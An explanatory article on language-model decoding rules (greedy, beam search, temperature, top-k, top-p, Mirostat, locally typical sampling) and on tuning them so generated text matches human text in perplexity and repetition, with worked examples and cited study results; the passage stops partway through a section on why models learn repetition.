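# Choosing decoding settings by comparing generated text with human text: Zipf's coefficient, perplexity and repetition

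## How a model's next word is picked, and why human text can serve as a target

A language model is a computer program that estimates what is likely to come next in a text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary. A separate procedure, called decoding, uses those probabilities to pick the next token. The same model can repeat one phrase endlessly under some decoding settings and produce near-gibberish under others. One way to choose settings is to generate text under each, measure a few statistical properties of the results, and keep the settings whose text is closest to human writing on those measures.

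### From raw scores to a text

The model's calculation ends in raw scores, or logits, one per token. They can be negative, and they have no fixed sum. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the values sum to 1. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support system with four candidate tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The exponentials of these scores are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which sum to 19.125, so the probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. A real vocabulary has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the softmax gives every one of them a probability above zero.

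Once the decoder has picked a token, it appends that token to the text, and the model computes a fresh list for the longer text. The loop runs until the decoder picks a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, in which the vertical bar means "given":

P(x_1, …, x_n) = P(x_1) × P(x_2 | x_1) × … × P(x_n | x_1, …, x_(n−1))

Every pick becomes part of the context for later picks, so one odd token early on can send the rest of the text astray.

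Many decoding rules draw the next token at random, according to the model's probabilities. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, cut into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. The dart is equally likely to land anywhere on the line, so a token with probability 0.45 comes up in about 45% of throws. Software uses a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 in place of the dart. Decoding rules differ in whether they choose at random and in how they adjust the probabilities first.

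### Rules that look for the most probable text

Greedy decoding throws no dart. It takes the token with the highest probability at every step:

x_t = the token v that maximises P(v | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text because it considers only the next token at each step. Suppose token A has probability 0.50 and token B 0.25, and the most probable token to follow has probability 0.30 after A and 0.90 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a two-token text with probability 0.15, whereas starting with B would have given 0.225.

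Beam search looks further ahead by keeping the K most probable partial texts, where K is the beam width. It extends each of them by every token in the vocabulary, then again keeps the best K. It is meant to find the complete text that maximises P(x_1, …, x_n), but it examines too few candidates to guarantee this. With a width of 2, it would have found the better text in the example above. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, put the usual width at 2 to 5. Every extra token lowers the product of probabilities, so implementations often correct for length.

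Both rules fail on stories and other free text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from the same year, the opening of a news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with a width of 32 soon began repeating the name of a Mexican university.

Part of the explanation is that the most probable text is not typical. Aboulalaâ illustrates this with a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The most probable run of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet it turns up only about once in 38,000 tries. Nearly all runs contain around 90 heads, with tails scattered among them. Human text likewise has less probable words scattered through it, and a rule that always picks the likeliest outcome leaves them out.

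### Rules that draw at random

Pure sampling draws each token from the model's own probabilities, unchanged. It is the only rule here that reproduces the model's distribution exactly, so it is the right choice for studying the model itself. Its weakness is the tail, the many tokens that each have a low probability at a given step. If the tail holds 3% of the probability, as Aboulalaâ supposes, a text of 500 tokens would contain 15 tail tokens on average, and the chance of its containing none is less than one in a million. Some of these will be good rare words, but others will make no sense, and the model then has to continue from them. When Holtzman and colleagues used pure sampling to continue the same unicorn story, the text drifted to "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a professor complaining about television reporters.

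The remaining three settings reshape the probabilities before the draw.

**Temperature** divides the raw scores by a number T before the softmax:

p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Applying a temperature T is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward likely tokens, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Any temperature above 0 can make unlikely tokens less or more probable, but never rules them out. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software usually treats that setting as a request for greedy decoding, as Hydari and Iqbal explain.

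**Top-k sampling** keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the rest to zero and rescales. If V_k is the set of tokens it keeps, then

q_i = p_i / Σ_(j in V_k) p_j for tokens in V_k, and q_i = 0 for all others

**Top-p sampling**, or nucleus sampling, uses the same rescaling on a different set. It sorts the tokens from most to least probable and keeps the smallest group V_p at the head of the list that satisfies

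Σ_(j in V_p) p_j ≥ p

Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p because no single k suits every position in a text. After "The capital of France is" (Aboulalaâ's example), one token has nearly all the probability, so k = 40 would include 39 poor candidates. After "The story begins with", hundreds of tokens may be reasonable, and the same k would exclude most of them. Top-p varies the number of candidates with the shape of the distribution.

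Five tokens are enough to see all of this at work. Let their probabilities be 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03.

| Rule | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D | Token E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.070 | 0.030 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.85 | 0.556 | 0.278 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.734 | 0.183 | 0.066 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
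| Temperature 2 | 0.348 | 0.246 | 0.191 | 0.130 | 0.085 |

With k = 2, only tokens A and B remain. Their probabilities sum to 0.75, and dividing each by 0.75 gives 0.667 and 0.333. With p = 0.85, A and B together fall below the threshold, so C is included too, and each probability is divided by the new total, 0.90. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, giving 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0225, 0.0049 and 0.0009. Dividing these by their sum, 0.3408, gives the values in the table. A temperature of 2 takes square roots instead, which makes token E almost three times as likely as it was originally.

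People often combine these settings, and the order in which they are applied can change the result. According to Aboulalaâ, the convention is temperature first, then top-k, then top-p. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the combined probability of A and B to 0.917, so top-p at 0.85 keeps only those two, with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20. In the reverse order, top-p keeps three tokens, and temperature then changes their probabilities to 0.746, 0.187 and 0.067. Xiao and Zhu's formula also applies temperature after truncation, to the tokens that remain. When temperature is combined only with top-k, the order makes no difference, because temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens.

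### Open-ended generation and tasks with a right answer

Whether generated text should resemble human text depends on the task. In open-ended generation, such as continuing a story or an article, many continuations are acceptable. Holtzman and colleagues distinguish this from directed generation, such as translation or summarisation, where the input closely constrains the output. They place some tasks, such as dialogue with a practical goal, between the two.

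Beam search is still useful for directed tasks. In the survey *Beyond Tokens*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) judge it well suited to translation and summarisation, but less so to dialogue and stories. Arithmetic allows even less variation in the output. When asked for the product of 17 and 24, a model that answers 408 every time is better than one that reproduces the range of answers people would give, including their mistakes. Settings for such a task can be chosen by the share of correct answers, since the statistics of human prose don't help.

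Model developers' advice follows the same division. Mistral, a French AI company, recommends a temperature of zero for an agent that classifies articles and a very low one for a mathematics assistant, and links greater randomness to brainstorming and novels. The Chinese company DeepSeek suggested a temperature of 0.0 for coding and mathematics and 1.25 for creative writing with its 2024 models. These are rules of thumb for users and are not based on human reference text.

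### Base models and post-trained models

The kind of model matters as much as the task. A base model has only been trained to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions, reason through problems or refuse certain requests, which produces a post-trained model. Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot is using a post-trained model.

Post-training moves a model's probabilities away from human writing. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) measured this on Reddit conversations using perplexity, which is higher the less probable a text is under the model. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B had a perplexity of 12.9 on human replies and 16.5 on its own replies. The instruction-tuned version scored 32.2 and 2.8. The base model's replies were somewhat less predictable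 than human text, a gap that mild truncation could close, while the tuned model's were far more predictable. The two versions received different prompts, which may account for some of the contrast. The size of the effect also varies by model, and a tuned 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral scored 13.4 on human replies and 10.4 on its own.

Evidence from psychology suggests that raising the temperature would only partly fix an over-predictable model. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability various models gave to each person's actual responses. Base models gave those responses more probability than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation for instruction-tuned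 models, but it grew from one generation of Qwen models to the next. The post-trained models' top guesses were also less accurate, which would not have happened if the models had only become more deterministic. Raising the temperature cannot fix this, because it does not change the top guess. The responses in these experiments were mostly not prose, so the finding is only indirect evidence about written text.

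Some current models do not let the user choose decoding settings. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-k and top-p. A contributor to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, reports that the company's reasoning models generally accept no sampling parameters either. Tuning these settings by comparison with human text is therefore mostly possible for people who run a model themselves or whose provider still exposes the settings.

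### Coming close to the human value

Human text is a natural target for a base model because it is what the model learned to predict. If the model had learned the distribution perfectly, pure sampling would yield text with the same statistics as human text, and nobody would need temperature or truncation. Real models are imperfect, and much of their error is in the tail of unlikely tokens. Training penalises a model by −log p for each token that occurs. This penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero, so training favours leaving a little probability on almost every token. Aboulalaâ therefore treats truncation as a correction for errors in the tail. Comparing generated text with the reference text, the human writing that supplies the target values, helps decide how much to correct.

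Decoding settings can be chosen so that generated text scores close to human text on a given measure. Let M(H) be the measure's value on the human reference text, and M(s) its value on text generated with settings s. The aim is to choose s so that the distance |M(s) − M(H)| is small. Holtzman and colleagues argued for this approach with perplexity, where lower had usually been treated as better. Text that is too predictable tends to be dull and repetitive, and text that is too unpredictable tends to become incoherent, so pushing perplexity to either extreme makes the writing worse.

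The comparison relies mainly on three measures. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability that a model gives to the tokens of a text. The repetition rate is the share of generated texts that end in a loop. Zipf's coefficient describes how steeply word frequency falls from the most common word to the rarest. For all three, the value for human text depends on the kind of writing. For example, the same base Qwen model had a perplexity of 12.9 on Reddit replies and 3.8 on messages that people had typed to chatbots. Anyone who wants a model to write short stories therefore needs short stories as the reference text.

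## Perplexity as a target instead of a minimum

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is under a given language model. The calculation starts from the surprise of each token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit: a token with probability 0.5 carries 1 bit of surprise, and each halving of the probability adds another. The average over the n tokens of a text is its cross-entropy, and perplexity is 2 raised to that power:

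H = −(1/n) × Σ_i log2 P(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

PPL = 2^H

Cross-entropy is an expected value over everything a source might produce. The average over one text is an estimate of it that gets more accurate as the text gets longer. Some authors use natural logarithms and raise e to the result, which gives the same perplexity.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.02. Their surprisals are 1, 2, 3.32 and 5.64 bits, which average 2.99, so the perplexity is about 7.95. People often read perplexity as a number of equally likely options, because a model choosing among eight equally likely tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 8. But four tokens with a probability of about 0.126 each also give 7.95, so perplexity doesn't show how much the probabilities vary within a text. Human text is uneven in this way. When Holtzman and colleagues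 plotted token probabilities along a passage, those of the human text varied far more than those of beam search.

### Scoring a model and scoring its output

People use perplexity for two purposes, and the better direction differs between them. Perplexity on human text is a test of the model. The text stays fixed, and a model that gives it more probability is a better predictor, so lower is better. There is also a floor:

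H(human, model) = H(human) + D(human ‖ model)

Here H(human) is the entropy of human text, its average surprise under the true human distribution. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the model's distribution equals the human one. No model can score below H(human), and a score closer to it always means a better model.

The perplexity of generated text tests the decoding settings, because the model stays fixed while the text changes. The predictability of human text no longer limits how low perplexity can go, and a decoder can push it toward 1 by repeating a phrase that the model predicts with near certainty. With GPT-2 Large, text from beam search had a perplexity of 1.48, while human text had a perplexity of 12.38. Since low perplexity is not evidence of good text, the target is the human value.

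The human and generated texts both need to be scored with the model's full distribution at temperature 1, even if the generated text was sampled with truncation. Under a truncated distribution, a single human word outside the permitted set would have zero probability, which would make the perplexity of the whole human text infinite.

### What changes the value

A target perplexity is only valid for the model used to compute it. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) reports that the same human-written stories had a perplexity of 16.33 under the model that generated the machine-written stories used for comparison, and 26.71 under an independent model.

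Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because perplexity is an average per token. If two models give a passage the same total probability, 2^−300, but one tokenizer cuts it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, the averages are 3 and 3.75 bits per token, and the perplexities are 8 and 13.5. Such differences are common. Zhou, Keuper and Fritz (2024), in *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling*, warn against comparing model families directly on the paper's decoding measures, partly because Llama-3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and Llama-2 has one of 32,000. Dividing the total surprise by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this particular problem.

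Perplexity also depends on the prompt and the length of the text. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) sampled many continuations of different prompts from GPT-2. A single upper limit on likelihood removed almost none of the samples for some prompts and nearly half for others. The average surprise of generated text can also rise or fall steadily as the text grows. A fair comparison therefore uses the openings of the human texts as prompts and cuts both versions to the same length. Holtzman and colleagues did roughly this with 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, each continuing the first 1 to 40 tokens of a web document.

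The perplexity of a set of texts also depends on how it is averaged. Two texts of equal length with average surprises of 2 and 6 bits per token have perplexities of 4 and 64. Their mean is 34, but pooling all the tokens gives 2^4, or 16. Either method is usable if it is applied to both the human and the generated texts.

### Why human text is not the most probable text

Beam search examines only a few candidates, so it may miss sentences that are both better and more probable. Holtzman and colleagues point out that this cannot fully explain its poor output, because the text it finds already has a much higher probability per token than human text.

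Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people don't write the most predictable text because of how they communicate. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people in conversation follow shared maxims, one of which is to be as informative as the exchange requires. A speaker who follows them avoids stating the obvious, but choosing the most predictable word at every step produces text that states little else. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that larger models trained in the same word-by-word way were unlikely to solve the problem.

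Grice's maxims may help to explain why human writing is as unpredictable as it is, but they don't explain why a model trained on that writing would misjudge how predictable it is. The writers of the training text already avoided the obvious, so obvious continuations should be rare in it, and an accurate model would give them little probability. Predicting one token at a time doesn't prevent this in principle, since a product of conditional probabilities can represent any distribution over texts.

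Probability theory alone explains why the single most probable text is unusual, as in the earlier example of 100 heads in a row. Meister and colleagues describe the general result. For a source with an average surprise of H bits per token, the typical set contains the texts of length T that satisfy

| −(1/T) × log2 P(x_1, …, x_T) − H | < ε

for some small ε. Provided the source behaves regularly enough over time, nearly all the probability falls inside this set as T grows, and the most probable text often lies outside it. For the earlier coin, H is 0.47 bits per toss, while an unbroken run of heads averages only 0.15. Even a flawless model would produce untypical text if a decoder searched for its most probable output.

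If a model were flawless, pure sampling would produce text with the same perplexity as human text, so a gap between the two indicates model error. For GPT-2 Large, the perplexity was 22.73 under pure sampling, against 12.38 for human text. The gap was smaller for the base Qwen2.5-14B model discussed earlier, although the texts and set-up were different. Model error also affects what the most probable texts look like. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers working on machine translation had earlier attributed the poor quality of the most likely outputs to low-quality training examples, and avoided the problem by training on a much smaller set that they had checked closely.

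Better models should need less truncation, but searching for the most probable story will remain a bad idea however good they become.

### The likelihood trap

Zhang and colleagues measured how human ratings change with likelihood. They gave the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 the first 20 words of a text and had it generate exactly 30 more tokens. Then 146 crowdworkers rated 100 continuations from across the range of likelihoods on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Ratings rose with likelihood until the total log-probability reached about −58, and then fell. Zhang and colleagues called this fall the likelihood trap. When the prompt was a sentence about a company's phone menu, a continuation with a log-probability of −229 was a jumble of letters and names, one at −86 made sense, and one at −23 repeated the prompt.

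The peak is at an average log probability of −1.94 per token over 30 tokens, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 6.9 if the logarithms are natural and 3.8 if they are base 2. Fewer than 0.5% of the texts from pure sampling were more probable than the peak, so the trap is mainly a danger for decoders that strongly favor likely tokens.

The ratings were noisy. In a check on pairwise judgements, agreement between raters was 0.196 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues also found that likelihood does not capture everything people value in a text. When they paired texts of equal total likelihood, raters clearly preferred those generated at temperature 0.7 to those from pure sampling. They also built a decoder that favoured likely texts but rejected any with a likelihood beyond the peak in ratings, and it did worse than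 temperature, top-k and top-p sampling.

### Keeping each token near its expected surprise

Since an average hides unevenness, a decoder might do better to control surprise at each token. Meister and colleagues built one on research in psycholinguistics, which suggests that speakers avoid words carrying very much or very little information. The expected surprise at step t is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution:

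H_t = −Σ_v P(v | context) × log2 P(v | context)

The hypothesis is that people choose words whose surprise is close to the expected surprise, H_t. In human texts from three generation tasks, the difference between actual and expected surprise clustered around zero.

An average difference of zero is weak evidence by itself, because tokens sampled from the model's own distribution also have an expected difference of exactly zero. The hypothesis depends on how tightly the differences for individual words cluster around zero, and some clustering is unavoidable wherever one token has almost all the probability.

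Locally typical sampling turns the idea into a truncation rule. It sorts tokens by the distance between their surprise and H_t, then keeps the closest ones until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold. The five tokens from the previous section have probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03, so H_t is 1.83 bits. Token B, at 2 bits, is closest to H_t, followed by A at 1 bit and C at 2.74 bits. A threshold of 0.2 keeps only B, whereas top-p at 0.2 would keep only A, the most probable token. With a threshold of 0.7, both rules keep A and B.

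Meister and colleagues tested the rule on story writing, using a version of GPT-2 Large that they had trained further on stories. A threshold of 0.2 came closest to human perplexity under the generating model, with 14.25 for the generated text and 16.33 for human text. Perplexities across nine decoding settings ranged from 7.07 to 25.67, but readers' average ratings for these settings all fell between 4.09 and 4.15, with human text at 4.12. For this model and this kind of text, coming closer to human perplexity made little difference to readers' ratings.

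### Mirostat: steering toward a chosen perplexity

With top-k or top-p, the only way to reach a target perplexity is to try settings and measure the results. *Mirostat* (Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) introduced a decoder that takes the target directly. The user sets a target average surprise, τ, and the decoder adjusts k after every token to stay near it.

Mirostat assumes that the model's next-token probabilities follow the pattern known as Zipf's law. If i is a token's rank, from most to least probable, and N is the size of the vocabulary, then

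p(i) = 1 / (C × i^s), where C = Σ_(n=1 to N) 1 / n^s

The exponent s sets how steeply the probabilities fall with rank. Assuming this pattern for a single prediction goes further than Zipf's law, which describes word counts over a body of text. The assumption implies that the surprise of the token at rank i is s × log2 i + log2 C, which climbs quickly over the first few ranks and slowly after that. With top-k, cross-entropy should therefore be very sensitive to k when k is small and barely change beyond about k = 2,000. With top-p, it should rise almost linearly with p. Basu and colleagues saw both patterns in text from the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters).

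The decoder keeps a running ceiling on surprise, μ, which starts at 2τ. It then repeats four steps for each token:

1. Estimate s from the probabilities of the 100 or so most likely tokens.
2. Convert the ceiling into a number of candidates: k = ((s − 1) × 2^μ / (1 − N^(1−s)))^(1/s).
3. Draw a token from the top k and compute its surprise, S.
4. Move the ceiling to correct the error: μ becomes μ − η × (S − τ), where η is a step size.

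With a target of 3 bits, the ceiling starts at 6 bits. If s is 1.1 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, k is about 8. If the sampled token has probability 0.02, its surprise is 5.64 bits, which is 2.64 bits above the target. With η = 0.1, the ceiling then drops to 5.74, and the next k is about 7 if s stays the same. A token with probability 0.5 would have raised the ceiling to 6.2.

A second version, which does not use Zipf's law and instead removes every token whose surprise exceeds μ, performed almost identically. In the experiments, Mirostat kept the average surprise close to the target up to about 5 bits. It could not go much higher, because pure sampling from this model averaged about 5.4 bits and removing unlikely tokens only lowers the average.

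Fixed settings did not reliably control perplexity over long texts. Basu and colleagues generated ten texts of 900 tokens from the same opening under each of several settings. When k or p was small, the average surprise fell as the text went on and repetition increased, which they call the "boredom trap". When k or p was large, surprise kept rising and the text became incoherent (the "confusion trap"). Surprise stayed steady at some middle values, as it did in the single human continuation, but finding those values took trial and error. A setting that matches human perplexity over 200 tokens may therefore not match it over 900.

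Perplexity was also closely tied to repetition. Basu and colleagues measured the percentage of tokens in a text that repeat an earlier one, which is 100 × (1 − distinct tokens / total tokens). This percentage fell almost linearly as cross-entropy rose, and for a given model, top-k, top-p, temperature and Mirostat all followed the same line. Repeats of longer phrases nearly vanished when cross-entropy exceeded roughly 2.5 to 3 bits. Cross-entropy alone does not determine repetition, however. Larger versions of GPT-2 repeated slightly less at the same cross-entropy, and an explicit penalty on repeated words lowered repetition without a matching change in cross-entropy. Causation may also run both ways, because a phrase that has already occurred is easier for the model to predict, which lowers cross-entropy. The experiments covered only GPT-2 and CTRL, a 2019 model from Salesforce.

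The closest match to human perplexity was not the text that readers liked best. Basu and colleagues showed 43 participants continuations of a passage about Claude Shannon and Alan Turing, with average surprises of 2.5, 3, 4 and 5 bits. Ratings for fluency, coherence and quality were highest at 3 bits, and more than half the participants took that text for human writing. The actual human continuation measured about 5.3 bits. Samples that Basu and colleagues published for the same passage give an idea of why:

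| Continuation | Average surprise (bits) | Perplexity | What the text is like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.4 | 1.47 | 2.8 | Repeats one sentence about a cipher |
| Mirostat, τ = 3 | 3.00 | 8.0 | Readable, with some absurd details |
| Mirostat, τ = 5 | 4.93 | 30 | Loses the subject and drifts into fragments |
| Human | 5.29 | 39 | Coherent, with names, dates and a quotation |
| Pure sampling | 6.34 | 81 | Incoherent |

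The two texts have nearly the same perplexity, but the human text is surprising because it contains specific facts that a small model could not predict, while the generated text is surprising because it has become incoherent. With a weak model, the setting that readers like best may therefore have a perplexity well below the human value. A target of 3 bits should also not be mistaken for a match to human writing. When Meister and colleagues ran Mirostat at that target, the generated stories had a perplexity of 8.14, close to the intended 2^3 but about half the human 16.33. Matching the human stories would have taken a target of about 4 bits.

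### Later tests on open models

Mirostat has had mixed results with newer models. Zhou and colleagues used Wikipedia to record which words can follow 593 sentence openings, then compared decoders at settings that admitted the same average number of surplus candidates. They measured recall, the size of the candidate set a decoder keeps divided by the size needed to cover all the recorded words. Across Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models, Mirostat had the second-best recall of five methods. At a medium level of surplus with Llama-3-8B, it scored 0.318, compared with 0.290 for top-k and 0.224 for top-p. This supports adjusting the number of candidates during generation, though the test doesn't measure the quality of whole texts.

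Mirostat did badly on tasks with right answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-2-7B solved between 3.5% and 5.7% with Mirostat and 13.2% with greedy decoding. Zhou and colleagues suspect the Zipf assumption, which fits ordinary language better than code or mathematics. The feedback could also be a cause. A worked solution contains many nearly certain tokens, and each one raises the ceiling, so k may be large at a point where only one number is correct. If so, the version without Zipf's law would fail too. *p-less Sampling* (2025) reports a similar weakness on mathematics and logic. With Llama and Mistral models, Mirostat scored lower in 11 of 12 comparisons than min-p, which removes tokens whose probability is less than a set fraction of the most likely token's.

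Mirostat also showed no advantage in creative writing, which is closer to what it was designed for. In *Min-k Sampling*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) had another language model compare its output with that of greedy decoding. At temperature 1, Mirostat won 48.2% of comparisons with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 48.4% with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. At temperature 3, its win rates fell to 1.4% and 18.0%, while min-p still won about half. They describe Mirostat as adjusting temperature, whereas the original adjusts k, so they may have run a different version. They also took their target of 5 bits, a perplexity of 32, from earlier studies instead of measuring human text with these models. An instruction-tuned model's own replies can have a perplexity below 3, so with this target Mirostat may hardly truncate. The experiment therefore tests a common default setting more than it tests matching the perplexity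 of human text.

The gap between likely text and human text still exists. *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 token choices in Wikipedia articles with Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model. Human writers often used tokens that the model ranked third to twelfth or lower, while standard decoders concentrated on the top two. Qwen3-8B is post-trained, which may explain some of that concentration.

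## Repetition: what counts as a loop and why models fall into one

A model can repeat one phrase until it reaches the length limit, or reuse words and phrases more often than a person would. Researchers measure these problems in different ways, so a repetition figure is hard to interpret without knowing how it was defined.

### Repetition within a text

Some definitions classify each text as either repetitive or not. Holtzman and colleagues counted a text as repetitive if it ended with at least three consecutive copies of the same phrase of two or more tokens. A looser version requires only two copies.

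Other definitions measure how much of a text consists of repeated n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, use this one:

rep-n = 1 − (number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams)

Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams divided by the total. For a single text it equals 1 − rep-n, but researchers often pool all the texts before counting, and then phrases shared between texts lower it too. The diversity product combines three lengths:

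diversity = (1 − rep-2) × (1 − rep-3) × (1 − rep-4)

The table covers the invented passage "The boat left at noon. It rained. It rained.", where each word and full stop counts as a token. It also shows what happens after a third "It rained." and after a further sentence, "Then we slept."

| Measure | Two copies | Three copies | Three copies, then a new sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more copies at the end | No | Yes | No |
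| Two or more copies at the end | Yes | Yes | No |
| rep-2 | 27% | 43% | 33% |
| rep-4 | 11% | 33% | 25% |
| Distinct-2 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Diversity product | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.35 |

The original passage is a loop under one test but not the other. Adding one new sentence to the end of the three-copy version reverses the results of both tests but changes the n-gram measures only moderately. Those measures also depend on length, because a longer text has more chances to reuse pairs such as "of the".

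Recent studies of longer outputs use stricter tests for a loop. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) requires at least five copies in a row of a span of four or more tokens, covering at least 60 tokens in total. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) requires the same 30-token sequence to appear at least 20 times, not necessarily in a row. Neither test would flag any version of the boat passage.

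### Repetition between texts

A model that wrote the same flawless story for every prompt would have no loops and a low rep-n. Self-BLEU is a measure of this kind of sameness. It builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation for the overlap between a text and one or more reference texts. If p_n is the share of the text's n-grams that also occur in the references, then

BLEU = B × (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4)

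where B is a penalty for texts that are too short. Self-BLEU uses the other texts in the same collection as references and averages the scores, so a higher value means that the texts are more alike. Holtzman and colleagues compared each of 1,000 texts with 4,999 others and found a value of 0.31 for human writing.

That value does not hold for other collections. In *RAID*, a dataset for testing detectors of machine-written text, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found a human self-BLEU of 7.64 on a scale of 0 to 100. Their eleven models scored between 5.39 and 23.9, and only the chat version of MPT-30B scored below the human texts. Half the texts from the open models were generated with a repetition penalty, which probably lowered those models' scores.

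Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) point out in *MAUVE* that repetition and self-BLEU each measure a single property of a text collection. Their measure, also called MAUVE, scores how close generated text is to human text overall, from 0 to 1.

### Why human text does not score zero

People repeat themselves for good reasons. Names, set phrases and words such as "the" recur in almost any long text. Li and colleagues quote a Wikipedia passage about the buttons on generals' overcoats that repeats "rows of" and "buttons in groups of" because brigadier generals' buttons differed from those of major and lieutenant generals only in number and grouping.

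*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured a rep-4 of 1.10% in 100-token passages of human text from Wikipedia. Holtzman and colleagues' loop test flagged 0.28% of human texts, or about 14 in 5,000. With so few cases, the rate would vary by chance across repeated samples of 5,000 texts, mostly between 0.13% and 0.43%.

Human text contains some repetition, so a setting that eliminates it also misses the human value. Xu and colleagues tested a model trained with a penalty on repeated tokens and phrases. With top-k sampling at k = 50, its rep-4 was 0.09%, far below the 1.10% of human text, while an ordinary model's was 1.60%. The less repetitive model was no closer to human text overall, with a MAUVE score of 0.93 against the ordinary model's 0.94.

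### How each copy makes the next more likely

Loops persist because each copy of a phrase makes another more likely. Holtzman and colleagues observed this for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect in a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, and fed each to the model 100 times in a row. They compared each token's probability in every copy with its probability in the first. In "I love oranges. I love oranges.", for example, the model can draw on the earlier "I love oranges" when it predicts the second "oranges".

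After one earlier copy of the text, more than 90% of its tokens had become more probable. Average probability then climbed with each copy until it levelled off. The effect was stronger for real sentences, which had higher probabilities to begin with, than for random strings. This helps explain why greedy decoding and beam search loop so readily. They produce highly probable sentences, which repetition reinforces most.

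The probability that a loop continues for another copy is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a ten-token sentence with a probability of 0.9 at every token, the product is 0.35, so the loop will probably end soon. At 0.99 per token, it is 0.90. At 0.999, the loop has a 90% chance of continuing for ten more copies.

Chen and Wang gave eleven current open instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, English and Chinese sentences repeated up to 200 times. Depending on the model, half the sentences had a probability of at least 0.9 on every token after between 5 and 71 copies.

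Top-p sampling can make a loop impossible to escape. Suppose p is 0.9 and the token that continues the loop has probability 0.92. Pure sampling leaves an 8% chance of picking something else, but top-p keeps only that token and raises its probability to 1. If this happens at every token in the repeated phrase, the loop never ends. In Chen and Wang's tests, top-p at 0.9 locked between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages, and pure sampling locked none. Lowering the temperature before applying top-p makes the problem worse. At a temperature of 0.7, an original probability of 0.823 is enough to lock a token.

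Even when a model can leave a loop, it may be too unlikely to do so before the output reaches its length limit. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B for lists, tables and other structured text. At a temperature of 0.6 with no truncation, 53 of 360 outputs looped until the 3,000-token limit, nearly as many as the 59 under the developer's recommended settings. At a temperature of 1, 24 did. Loops were less common in prose. Under recommended settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of structured outputs and in no prose, and Llama-3.1-8B looped in 16% of structured outputs and 7% of prose.

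### Where the tendency comes from

Researchers disagree about why models learn to reinforce repetition. One explanation is that their training data is repetitive. Li and colleagues sorted each of five datasets by rep-2, divided it into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text under greedy decoding and amplified the repetition in their data more than tenfold.

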